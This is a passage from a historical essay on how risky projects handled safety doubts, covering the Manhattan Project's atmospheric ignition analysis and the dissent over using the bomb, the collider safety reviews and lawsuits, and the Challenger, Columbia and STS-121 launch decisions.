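In the summer of 1942, when about eight physicists were meeting in Berkeley, California, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. An atomic bomb splits the nuclei, or dense cores, of heavy atoms, and the heat might make the nuclei of light atoms fuse, which also releases energy. Teller hoped to build a more powerful bomb on this principle, but he saw that the nitrogen in the air might fuse too. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction could spread around the planet.

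Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men thought they needed further experiments to settle the matter. Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, worked on the problem himself. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) reproduces an interview in which Bethe recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed with him.

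Teller later had Emil Konopinski study the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. The fullest surviving version of the analysis is report LA-602, which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946, 13 months after the first test. The wartime reasoning was probably similar, but LA-602 can't show exactly what the physicists knew when they set off the bomb.

### The calculation

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it.

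They first worked out the gain. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can form a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus (an alpha particle) and release 17.7 MeV. An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit of energy, and an ordinary flame releases only a few millionths of one per atom. The average gain for each nitrogen nucleus is

energy gained per second = ½ × *N* × ⟨σ*v*⟩ × 17.7 MeV

Here *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, *v* is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and σ is the "cross section", the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets mean an average over all collisions, and the factor of one half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei.

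Nobody had measured the cross section for nitrogen, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would fuse whenever they touched and that every fusion would release the full 17.7 MeV.

The main energy loss comes from radiation. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. These X-rays pass through the air and carry energy away without heating more nitrogen.

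Konopinski, Marvin and Teller then divided the loss by the gain to get a "safety factor". If it is above 1, the air loses energy faster than fusion supplies it and the reaction dies out. The factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures, but it falls as the air gets hotter and reaches about 1.6 at 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees).

The safety margin was larger than a factor of 1.6, because no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. The first one heated the air to a few million degrees. The hot region would also have to be very large, because an alpha particle travels about 57 metres through air before it loses its energy, and most of the energy would escape from a smaller region. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would have taken roughly 100 million times the energy the first bomb could have put into it. In a larger fireball, electrons would lose more energy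 to the light around them, which adds to the margin.

The three physicists still concluded that they couldn't exclude some more complicated form of burning, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Wiescher and Langanke report that physicists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, measured the reaction with a purpose-built accelerator in the early 1950s and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the result mattered. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood showed that a self-sustaining nuclear explosion couldn't spread through the Earth's air or oceans under any circumstances.

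### Who saw it, and "three in a million"

Compton was one of the few people senior enough to stop the work, but Bethe told Horgan that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's much better ones. The government kept LA-602 secret until the 1970s.

The public heard little about the episode until 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been above three in a million, and that it came out slightly lower. Horgan gives the threshold as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

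Compton may never have set such a threshold. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quoted remarks repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". LA-602 supports Bethe in one respect, since it compares energy rates and does not estimate the odds. But in October 1945 Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because they had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison.

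Most people at the test treated the possibility of igniting the atmosphere as a joke, and Fermi offered to take bets on it. But the flash was much longer and brighter than James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser to the project, had expected, and he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

The project never asked outsiders whether they accepted the risk. Saunders notes that most members of Congress didn't know the project existed. Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), found no evidence that the scientists took the question to civilian authorities. In Germany, a version of the question did reach Hitler. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without end and got no clear answer. Hitler disliked that possibility, but Germany set its bomb project aside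 for other reasons.

Percy Bridgman, a Nobel-winning physicist who studied high pressures, objected in a letter in March 1946, before the first underwater test. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but as an outsider he thought the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He also feared that the public might turn against science if it learned how flimsy the reasoning had been. The letter reached Groves, but it isn't clear that it changed anything.

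That month, after three bombs had already exploded, Bethe published a simpler argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by former Manhattan Project scientists. He argued that nuclear reactions in the air or water around a bomb would be less frequent than in stars, and that even in stars the important reactions are very slow. At the sun's temperature, carbon would take several million years to burn up. Outsiders could follow this reasoning without access to secret reports.

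Teller raised a factual objection, and it was handled as it should have been. He could say what calculation would answer it, capable colleagues did the calculation, and he accepted the result. It also helped that he was an insider whom Oppenheimer listened to, that the answer was reassuring, and that getting it didn't require delaying the project.

### The Interim Committee and its scientists

Many of the project's scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. *The atomic bomb* (2026), a history of the weapon, reports that a notable fraction were Jewish refugees from the Nazis. Germany surrendered in May 1945, which left Japan as the only possible target.

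That month Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, formed the Interim Committee to advise on using the bomb and on postwar atomic policy. Its members were nearly all civilians, including Conant and James Byrnes, who represented President Truman. Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, all project leaders, served as its Scientific Panel. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says the panel existed partly to appease scientists who were uneasy about using the bomb.

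The committee could only advise, whereas *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board with binding authority for a government AI project. On 31 May some members discussed over lunch whether to demonstrate the bomb to Japan before using it on a city. They worried that the bomb might fail, that Japan might move prisoners of war to the site, or that a harmless explosion wouldn't impress Japan's leaders. The next day the committee heard from executives of four companies working on the project and concluded that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning.

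Some scientists at Compton's Chicago laboratory disagreed. One of them, James Franck, had joined the project on the condition that he could tell someone at the highest level his views on using the bomb. He led a group that finished *The Franck Report* (1945) on 11 June, ten days after the committee reached its conclusion. *The Franck Report* argued that scientists could no longer disclaim responsibility for how people used their discoveries, because nuclear power was far more dangerous than any earlier invention.

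Most of their case, though, consisted of predictions. They warned that other countries might have bombs within ten years, so the United States couldn't rely on a monopoly. They also argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for any agreement to control the weapon. They recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many countries in a desert or on a barren island. Their objections were mainly objections of fact, but no experiment could test them in time. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb four years later, much sooner than Groves had expected, but nobody knows whether a demonstration would have prevented the arms race.

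Franck took the report to Washington but didn't get to see Stimson. Stimson received it with a letter in which Compton, the dissenters' superior, pointed out that the report did not mention the lives that using the bomb might save.

The Scientific Panel replied to the committee on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel reported that their colleagues were divided, and described both sides fairly. They could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before it was used. They ended by saying that scientists had no special competence to solve the political, social and military problems the bomb raised.

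That admission was honest, but it made the panel's advice on the main question less authoritative than it looked. The four physicists' expertise could help them judge how impressive an explosion would be, but they were no better placed than Franck's group to answer the political question of whether seeing one would make the Japanese government surrender.

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee sided with the panel on 21 June. The committee confirmed its earlier advice to use the bomb without warning against a war plant surrounded by other buildings, and suggested that Truman mention a new weapon to the Allies when they met in Germany. The dissenters had got the idea of a demonstration considered a second time, but they hadn't changed the result.

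Ralph Bard, the under-secretary of the navy and a member of the committee, then changed his mind. He wrote on 27 June that Japan should get two or three days' warning. He believed Japan might be looking for a chance to surrender. He also made a moral argument, that a humanitarian nation that believed in fair play owed its enemy a warning. Bard had no veto, and his memorandum didn't change the committee's advice.

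### The poll

On 12 July Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, polled its scientists at Compton's request. The 150 who answered chose among five options:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring a quick surrender at the lowest cost in American military lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
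| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Hold a public demonstration but don't use the bomb militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The meaning of the result depends on what the 69 people who chose the second option understood by a "military demonstration", which could mean bombing a city or striking a thinly populated base. If they meant a city, 61 per cent of the scientists supported something like what happened, but if they meant a limited strike, 85 per cent wanted a less destructive first step than the government took. Compton told his superiors that the most popular option matched his own preference. The scientists also voted without an organised discussion, so the poll recorded their first reactions.

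This poll couldn't show Stimson how many of the bomb's makers would have accepted the attack on Hiroshima. A clearer poll would have, though it wouldn't necessarily have been a better guide to what was right.

### The petition that Truman never saw

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian-born physicist in Chicago, had helped start the project in 1939 by drafting a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. In May 1945 he tried to see Truman, whose staff sent him to Byrnes instead. The meeting went badly, and in July Szilárd began a petition.

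The final version of the petition, dated 17 July, had 70 signatures. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. The signatories objected on moral grounds, arguing that a country which used the bomb for destruction without first offering terms might bear responsibility for starting an era of devastation. They didn't claim that the bomb would fail or that it wouldn't shorten the war.

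Oppenheimer stopped the petition from circulating at Los Alamos. Teller, who had received a copy there, refused to sign it. In Chicago, Szilárd agreed to send it through official channels so that nobody could accuse the signatories of breaking security. He gave it to Compton on 19 July. On 24 July Compton sent it with the poll results to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy. Nichols forwarded it to Groves on 25 July, the same day the army issued the order to drop the bombs. Groves kept the petition until 1 August, when a messenger took it to Stimson's office. Truman was still abroad and never saw it. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

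Saunders writes that the petition went to Byrnes, but Szilárd met Byrnes on 28 May, weeks before the petition existed. Even if every official passed the petition on correctly, a delay by one of them could make it useless. The dissenters had a way to submit their objection, but no guarantee of when it would reach the person with authority to act on it. Meanwhile, Groves had been looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law.

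A faster messenger probably would not have changed Truman's mind, since his advisers had already considered and rejected similar arguments. The scientists had more influence once the bomb was no longer secret. Later in 1945 many of them campaigned against a bill that the Interim Committee had helped prepare, because they thought it would give the military too much control over atomic research. Congress dropped the bill and created a civilian commission the following year.

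### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944. He had agreed to work on the bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. By his own account, he was shocked to hear Groves say at a dinner that March that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When he learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave.

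His objection was about values, but a change in the facts prompted it. He had already decided that the German threat justified the work, so he had no reason to stay once it disappeared. Saunders similarly recommends that people in a race write down in advance when they would stop.

Security officers confronted Rotblat with a file of allegations that he planned to give secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that parts of it were false, and they let him go on the condition that he didn't tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. The project lost one physicist among thousands of staff, and his colleagues didn't hear his argument for leaving, which might have persuaded some of them.

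Rotblat later wrote that many of those who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and had put off the question of how to use it. He spent the rest of his career campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

### Black holes and strange matter

In 1999, physicists again had to consider whether an experiment could destroy the world, this time in public. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer, wrote to Scientific American to ask whether it might create a black hole. In a published reply, the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that idea but mentioned another possible danger, and newspapers covered the story.

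Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked Wilczek and three other physicists to examine the dangers. Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek considered three in their 1999 review:

- A tiny black hole might form and swallow the Earth. They found that the forces involved were absurdly too small to make one.
- Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a collision might tip it into another. The change would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
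- The collider might make a "strangelet", a lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. A dangerous one would absorb ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter.

The physicists acknowledged the danger in a passage that *The Strange Matter of Planetary Destruction* reproduces: "We know of no barrier to the rapid growth of a dangerous strangelet." They based their reassurance on how unlikely one was to form. It could happen only if large strangelets were stable, medium-sized ones lasted long enough to matter, they had the negative charge needed to attract nuclei, and the collider could make them. The physicists gave reasons to doubt each condition, especially the last.

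They also pointed to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Moon for billions of years with more energy than the collider could produce. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should already have turned into strange matter.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, used a similar argument in 2008 for its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Five physicists calculated that natural collisions on Earth had already been equivalent to about 100,000 runs of the LHC's entire planned programme.

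The cosmic-ray argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is almost still, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and some of the products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. A stable black hole with no electric charge is the hardest case. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed it in 2008 by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would stop such a black hole even at high speed. Astronomers still observe old stars of both kinds.

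CERN therefore had three arguments, and if one failed, the others could still hold. According to established physics, the LHC couldn't make black holes. Any it did make should evaporate almost at once, and if they didn't, the survival of old stars showed that they were harmless.

### Critics of the safety reviews

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent accepted that disaster was very unlikely but objected to how the physicists decided what risk was small enough. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz had used evidence from stars to put the chance of a strangelet disaster at Brookhaven below 2 in 100 million, which they considered reassuring. Kent pointed out that, with six billion people alive, this limit still allowed 120 expected deaths. The most conservative limit in the Brookhaven review allowed 60,000.

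These figures were upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. Busza and his colleagues relied mainly on their theoretical arguments, although in an early version they too had suggested that the astronomical limits were enough. Kent argued that nobody would approve a physics experiment that was expected to kill 120 people. He calculated that, to be consistent with ordinary radiation safety policy, the chance of global catastrophe could be no higher than about 1 in 10 billion a year, even if future generations were ignored. He wanted society to agree on a limit, with advice from experts who had no stake in the experiment, well before anyone proposed one. Otherwise the physicists could see what level of risk their evidence could rule out and then call that level acceptable.

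Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a further problem in 2010. A calculated risk is correct only if the calculation is sound, so the full risk is

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at 1 in a billion, 1 in 1,000 such arguments contains a serious mistake, and the risk without a valid argument is 1 in 10,000. The second part of the sum is then 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the risk that the physicists calculated. These figures are invented, but scientists retract papers often enough to make it hard to trust any single argument to one part in a billion. The three researchers didn't conclude that the LHC was dangerous, and a flaw in a safety argument doesn't make a machine unsafe.

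The same calculation shows why several arguments are better than one. If a second argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being mistaken, and the mistakes are independent, both fail only once in a million cases, and the total risk falls back to nearly 1 in a billion. The risk falls much less if both arguments rest on the same doubtful assumption.

This also answers Bethe's complaint that ignition was never a matter of probabilities. The laws of physics may have fixed the outcome, but Bethe could still have made a mistake in predicting it. The Berkeley group did misjudge a related question that summer, when it thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Bethe told Horgan that igniting deuterium later proved very difficult.

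In *LA-602 vs. RHIC Review* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the physicists' audience affected how candid they were. He thought Teller and his colleagues could admit a remaining possibility of disaster because only other scientists would read their secret report, whereas the Brookhaven reviewers, whose report was public, knew that any admission might threaten their field's funding. He concluded that an honest assessment might have to be secret. Readers replied that Teller and his colleagues may have been frank simply because the government was going to pay for bombs anyway, and that a secret assessment can't help society decide whether to accept a risk. The second reply seems decisive when outsiders bear the danger. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist, had suggested a better remedy in 2000, in which one team of experts would assess the risk and another would try as hard as it could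 to show that the experiment was dangerous.

### In court

Wagner sued to stop the Brookhaven collider and failed. In March 2008 he and Luis Sancho sued the United States government in Hawaii over the LHC, arguing that officials should have assessed its environmental effects before helping to pay for it. The judge dismissed the case that September because the United States had provided less than a tenth of the construction money and didn't control the project, so the law on environmental assessments didn't apply. She acknowledged that the debate concerned more than just physicists, but didn't rule on whether the collider was safe.

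An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. The judges found that Wagner had shown only a speculative fear, and that in any case the government's failure to write an environmental report would not cause the destruction of the Earth.

In August 2008, the European Court of Human Rights also refused an emergency request to stop the LHC. In 2010, Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a woman who wanted her government to intervene. The court held that she had to explain plausibly how the experiment could cause the harm she feared, however great that harm, and that a general distrust of physics wasn't enough.

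The German ruling is sensible, because if the size of an imagined disaster were enough, anyone could stop any project by imagining that it would end the world. But together the cases left a gap. A citizen could lose because the court had no power over the project, and CERN, as an international organisation, had legal immunity in the countries that hosted it. If the objectors had been right, it is hard to name a court that would have stopped the collider in time.

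### Who judged the risk and who could stop the project

In all three projects, the people who judged the safety had a stake in going ahead. Teller and Bethe were building the bomb, Busza led one of the experiments at the Brookhaven collider, and four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 review worked at CERN. They were also among the few people who understood the physics, which is why their employers chose them. The collider reviews had the great advantage of being public. Kent could check the Brookhaven reasoning and outside physicists examined CERN's, but nobody outside the Manhattan Project could check Bethe's.

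Compton, Groves and the president could have stopped the first atomic test. Marburger and the Department of Energy, which owned the laboratory, could have stopped the Brookhaven collider, and CERN's management and its council of 20 European states could have stopped the LHC. None of them had published beforehand what finding would make them stop. None of the projects sought the consent of the rest of the world, which would have shared the danger.

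The doubts also came from people with different standing. Teller was a colleague, and his question reached the project's leaders within weeks. Wagner was an outsider without much standing in physics, and Brookhaven commissioned its review after the press had taken an interest. Both questions deserved a calculation. A project will miss some dangers if it investigates only the questions its own respected members raise, but it can't stop for every stranger's letter and still get started.

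### What a harmless outcome proves

The first atomic test didn't ignite the atmosphere, and Brookhaven's collider has run since 2000 and the LHC has collided particles since 2009, both without disaster. These outcomes show that anyone certain of disaster was wrong, but they are almost no help in judging whether there was a small risk.

Suppose that before the first test someone gave equal odds to two theories, one that ignition was impossible and the other that each test had a three in a million chance of causing it. One harmless test would barely change those odds. It would take about 230,000 harmless tests to halve the odds of the dangerous theory relative to the safe one. Countries have exploded about 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere, and even if each had carried that risk, the chance that all of them would be harmless was more than 99.8 per cent.

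Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in 2005 that the Earth's long survival doesn't show that natural catastrophes of this kind are rare, because a destroyed planet has no observers. They used the ages of planets instead. If such events often destroyed planets, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that these natural catastrophes sterilise a planet less than once in a billion years on average.

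The best evidence that the first test was safe is therefore the physics, including the measurements at Oak Ridge, rather than the fact that everyone survived. The good result also doesn't show that the physicists' methods were reliable. On 1 March 1954, Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected about six megatons (six million tonnes of TNT). They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, but it reacted, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. Radioactive fallout sickened people on other islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died.

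## Crewed spaceflight: launching over a recorded objection

By January 1986 NASA, the American space agency, had flown the space shuttle 24 times and brought every crew home, a record of success that the builders of the first bomb did not have. Before each flight, it also held formal reviews at which the people responsible had to say whether they were ready. After two disasters, investigators questioned those people at length, so the public can see who objected, who heard the objections and what they did next.

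### The night before Challenger

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the ground. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that it might be only 26°F (−3°C) in Florida when the shuttle Challenger launched the next morning. On the coldest earlier flight, the rings were at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past the first ring.

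The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening from participants' testimony. At about 8:45 p.m., 34 people at three sites began a telephone conference. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that rubber stiffens in the cold. As the booster ignites, the joint opens slightly, and the first ring must close the gap within a fraction of a second. Boisjoly compared using a cold ring to filling a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. If the first ring sealed too slowly, the second might no longer be able to seal the joint. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

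The engineers' charts supported this recommendation only weakly. They showed a bad leak on the coldest flight, but somebody on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that he had inspected the hardware from both flights and found much more soot after the cold one. He couldn't quantify his concern when asked. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get measurements of how well the rings sprang back.

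The discussion compared damaged flights with each other and left out the undamaged ones. Later in its report, the commission looked at all 24 flights. Heat had damaged rings on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones. Anyone who made this comparison could have answered the point about the warm flight, but couldn't have used it to predict exactly what would happen at 26°F.

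Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, argued that the second ring would seal if the first didn't. He also complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and that under that rule NASA might have to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

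Thiokol's managers left the call for what was meant to be five minutes and stayed off for about thirty. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, testified that NASA had told Thiokol to reassess its data, but Mulloy denied this. In Utah, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again with photographs and a sketch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers.

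At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later said that he had done all he could, and that managers had the right to decide after hearing from an engineer.

Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had shifted. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove that the motor would fail. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

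### The people who never heard

McDonald kept arguing for a delay. He told the NASA managers beside him that he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the conditions the motor was qualified for. They replied that the decision wasn't his concern and that they would pass on his worries as advice.

Around 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. They discussed the weather facing the booster recovery ships but didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy later said that the dispute belonged at his level and that he considered it resolved. Neither Aldrich, nor the launch director, nor Jesse Moore, the top official in the launch decision chain, knew that Thiokol had objected. The launch director testified that he wouldn't have launched if he had known.

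Another objection reached the right person but was worded unclearly. Rockwell, the company that built the shuttle's orbiter, feared that ice on the launch tower might damage the heat-resistant tiles. The head of its space division told his staff to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought the launch unsafe. At the final management meeting, however, a Rockwell vice-president said only that the company "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this to mean a small extra risk, and NASA's engineers recommended going ahead. Another Rockwell vice-president admitted that he had never used the words "no-go".

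Failed seals in a joint of the right-hand booster, not the ice, caused the accident. Hot gas escaped through the joint, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

### How damage became normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decision to a gradual process she called the "normalisation of deviance", and rejected the idea that NASA's managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. In this process, a group finds a problem that its design doesn't allow for, studies it, and finds a reason to tolerate it. The group then judges the next problem against what it has already tolerated, so each slightly worse case looks normal.

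The history of the O-rings fits this description. The designers hadn't expected hot gas to damage the rings. When it did, Thiokol cut pieces out of some rings, found that they still sealed, and concluded that the design had a margin of safety. Aldrich testified that the booster project stopped classing the damage as an anomaly, so nobody logged it in the system that would have alerted him. In July 1985, after a primary ring failed to seal on an earlier flight, NASA made the problem a formal obstacle to launching. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row without Moore or Aldrich knowing. On Vaughan's account, people did all this by following their organisation's rules. Those rules also favoured quantitative arguments, which Boisjoly didn't have.

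Boisjoly put more of the blame on the managers. In July 1985 he had warned Thiokol in a memo that a failed joint could cost lives. He told the commission that he had felt pressure from NASA during the call, and that no engineer in the room in Utah had spoken in favour of launching.

Vaughan's account of gradual acceptance explains the years before the launch well. Even Boisjoly had accepted some damage to the rings in ordinary weather, and he explained in one of his charts that night why Thiokol had kept flying. But gradual acceptance doesn't explain the last evening, when the engineers saw that the cold was outside their experience and said so clearly. Four managers overruled them without any new test result, which fits Boisjoly's account better.

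After Boisjoly and McDonald testified, Thiokol moved them to lesser jobs. Members of Congress protested, and the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint.

### Columbia and the missing pictures

In January 2003 a 1.67-pound (760-gram) piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after liftoff and struck the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day and wanted the wing photographed in orbit, which the military might have been able to do. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that staff had made three requests for images and that NASA had obtained none.

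Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked who needed the pictures. She found no formal requirement for them, and NASA withdrew a request already on its way to the military. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who wanted the images, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but didn't send it to his superiors. The board found that managers wanted evidence of danger before they would ask for pictures, but the engineers needed the pictures to get that evidence. On 1 February, hot air entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and all seven crew members died.

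Taking the pictures would have put nobody in danger and might have made a rescue possible. At the board's request, NASA later examined what it could have done if it had found the damage early, and concluded that a hurried launch of another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been risky but feasible.

Foam had hit shuttles since the first flight, and NASA had come to treat the damage mainly as a repair job. A few months before foam fatally damaged Columbia, foam from the same part of the tank had struck a booster, and NASA had kept flying. Like the volunteers in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, its managers were too reassured by a near miss.

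The board recommended making an independent authority outside the shuttle programme responsible for technical requirements "and all waivers to them" (reproduced in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar by Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023). Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Mulloy had waived the launch constraint on his own booster six times, which he couldn't have done under this arrangement.

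NASA first gave this power to individual "warrant holders" outside the projects. It later moved to a system in which engineering and safety staff work alongside the project's managers but have their own funding and chain of command. These staff rule on requests to depart from technical standards. Under NASA's governance handbook, however, the project manager remains ultimately responsible for safety (NASA, 2020). The engineers and safety officers get their authority from the administrator, who heads the agency, so they are independent of the project but still answer to NASA's leadership.

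### Two no-gos for Discovery

The new arrangements faced a serious test in 2006. On the first flight after the Columbia disaster, the shuttle Discovery's tank had shed another large piece of foam. NASA removed the part that had failed. The most worrying foam left on the tank was in the "ice/frost ramps", which covered the metal brackets holding pipes and cables in place. According to models, pieces weighing up to 0.2 pounds (90 grams) could come off and destroy a shuttle if they hit the worst possible spot, although the heaviest piece known to have come off weighed less than half as much. Engineers tried a new design in a wind tunnel, but it did worse than the old one.

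NASA rated the danger "probable/catastrophic". *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) explains that this meant foam from the ramps would probably cause a catastrophe over 100 or so flights. Discovery's next mission, STS-121, would be the first shuttle flight with a system that NASA formally classed as an unacceptable risk.

The go/no-go flight readiness review, held about two weeks before launch, lasted two days and filled a room for about 250 people. When the chairman polled the board, everyone said go except the chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes a propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres that also called the risk unacceptable. But engineers weren't united against managers. The office responsible for the tank said go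 on condition that NASA redesign the ramps as soon as it could.

Michael Griffin, the administrator, decided to launch. He gave his reasons the same day at a press conference, which NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006) records in full. He argued that the risk was to the vehicle and not to the crew, because if foam damaged Discovery during ascent, it would still reach orbit, where the crew could inspect it and shelter in the International Space Station. The station could support them for about 82 days, and Atlantis could be ready to fetch them in under 50. Russian capsules offered another way home. Griffin admitted he would have had to think harder about launching without these options.

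He also doubted that the danger was "probable". These ramps had never caused the loss of a vehicle in 114 shuttle flights. He wanted a better design, but a hurried change might make things worse, and engineers needed data from real flights to understand how the foam failed. NASA also had to finish building the station before the shuttle retired in 2010, and a long delay might force it to rush six flights into the last year, when the pressure to take risks would be greater.

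### Weighing Griffin's reasons

The flight record was weaker evidence than Griffin suggested. If the ramps had a 1 per cent chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight, a catastrophe within 100 flights would be probable (63 per cent), but there would still be a 32 per cent chance of 114 flights without one. The record therefore couldn't rule out the engineers' rating. Griffin had a stronger case that a catastrophe was unlikely over the 16 remaining flights. At 1 per cent per flight, the chance would have been about 15 per cent, and he planned to use the old ramps for only a few of those flights.

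His best argument was the distinction between vehicle and crew, but he overstated it when he said that NASA wasn't risking the crew. The ramps' risk to the crew was the chance of damage the crew couldn't repair multiplied by the chance that the rescue would fail. If the first was 1 per cent and the second 10 per cent, this would be 1 in 1,000, in addition to the other dangers of a shuttle flight. Atlantis would have flown with the same kind of ramps, so if Discovery's damage had shown that they were more dangerous than NASA believed, the rescue would have looked more dangerous too.

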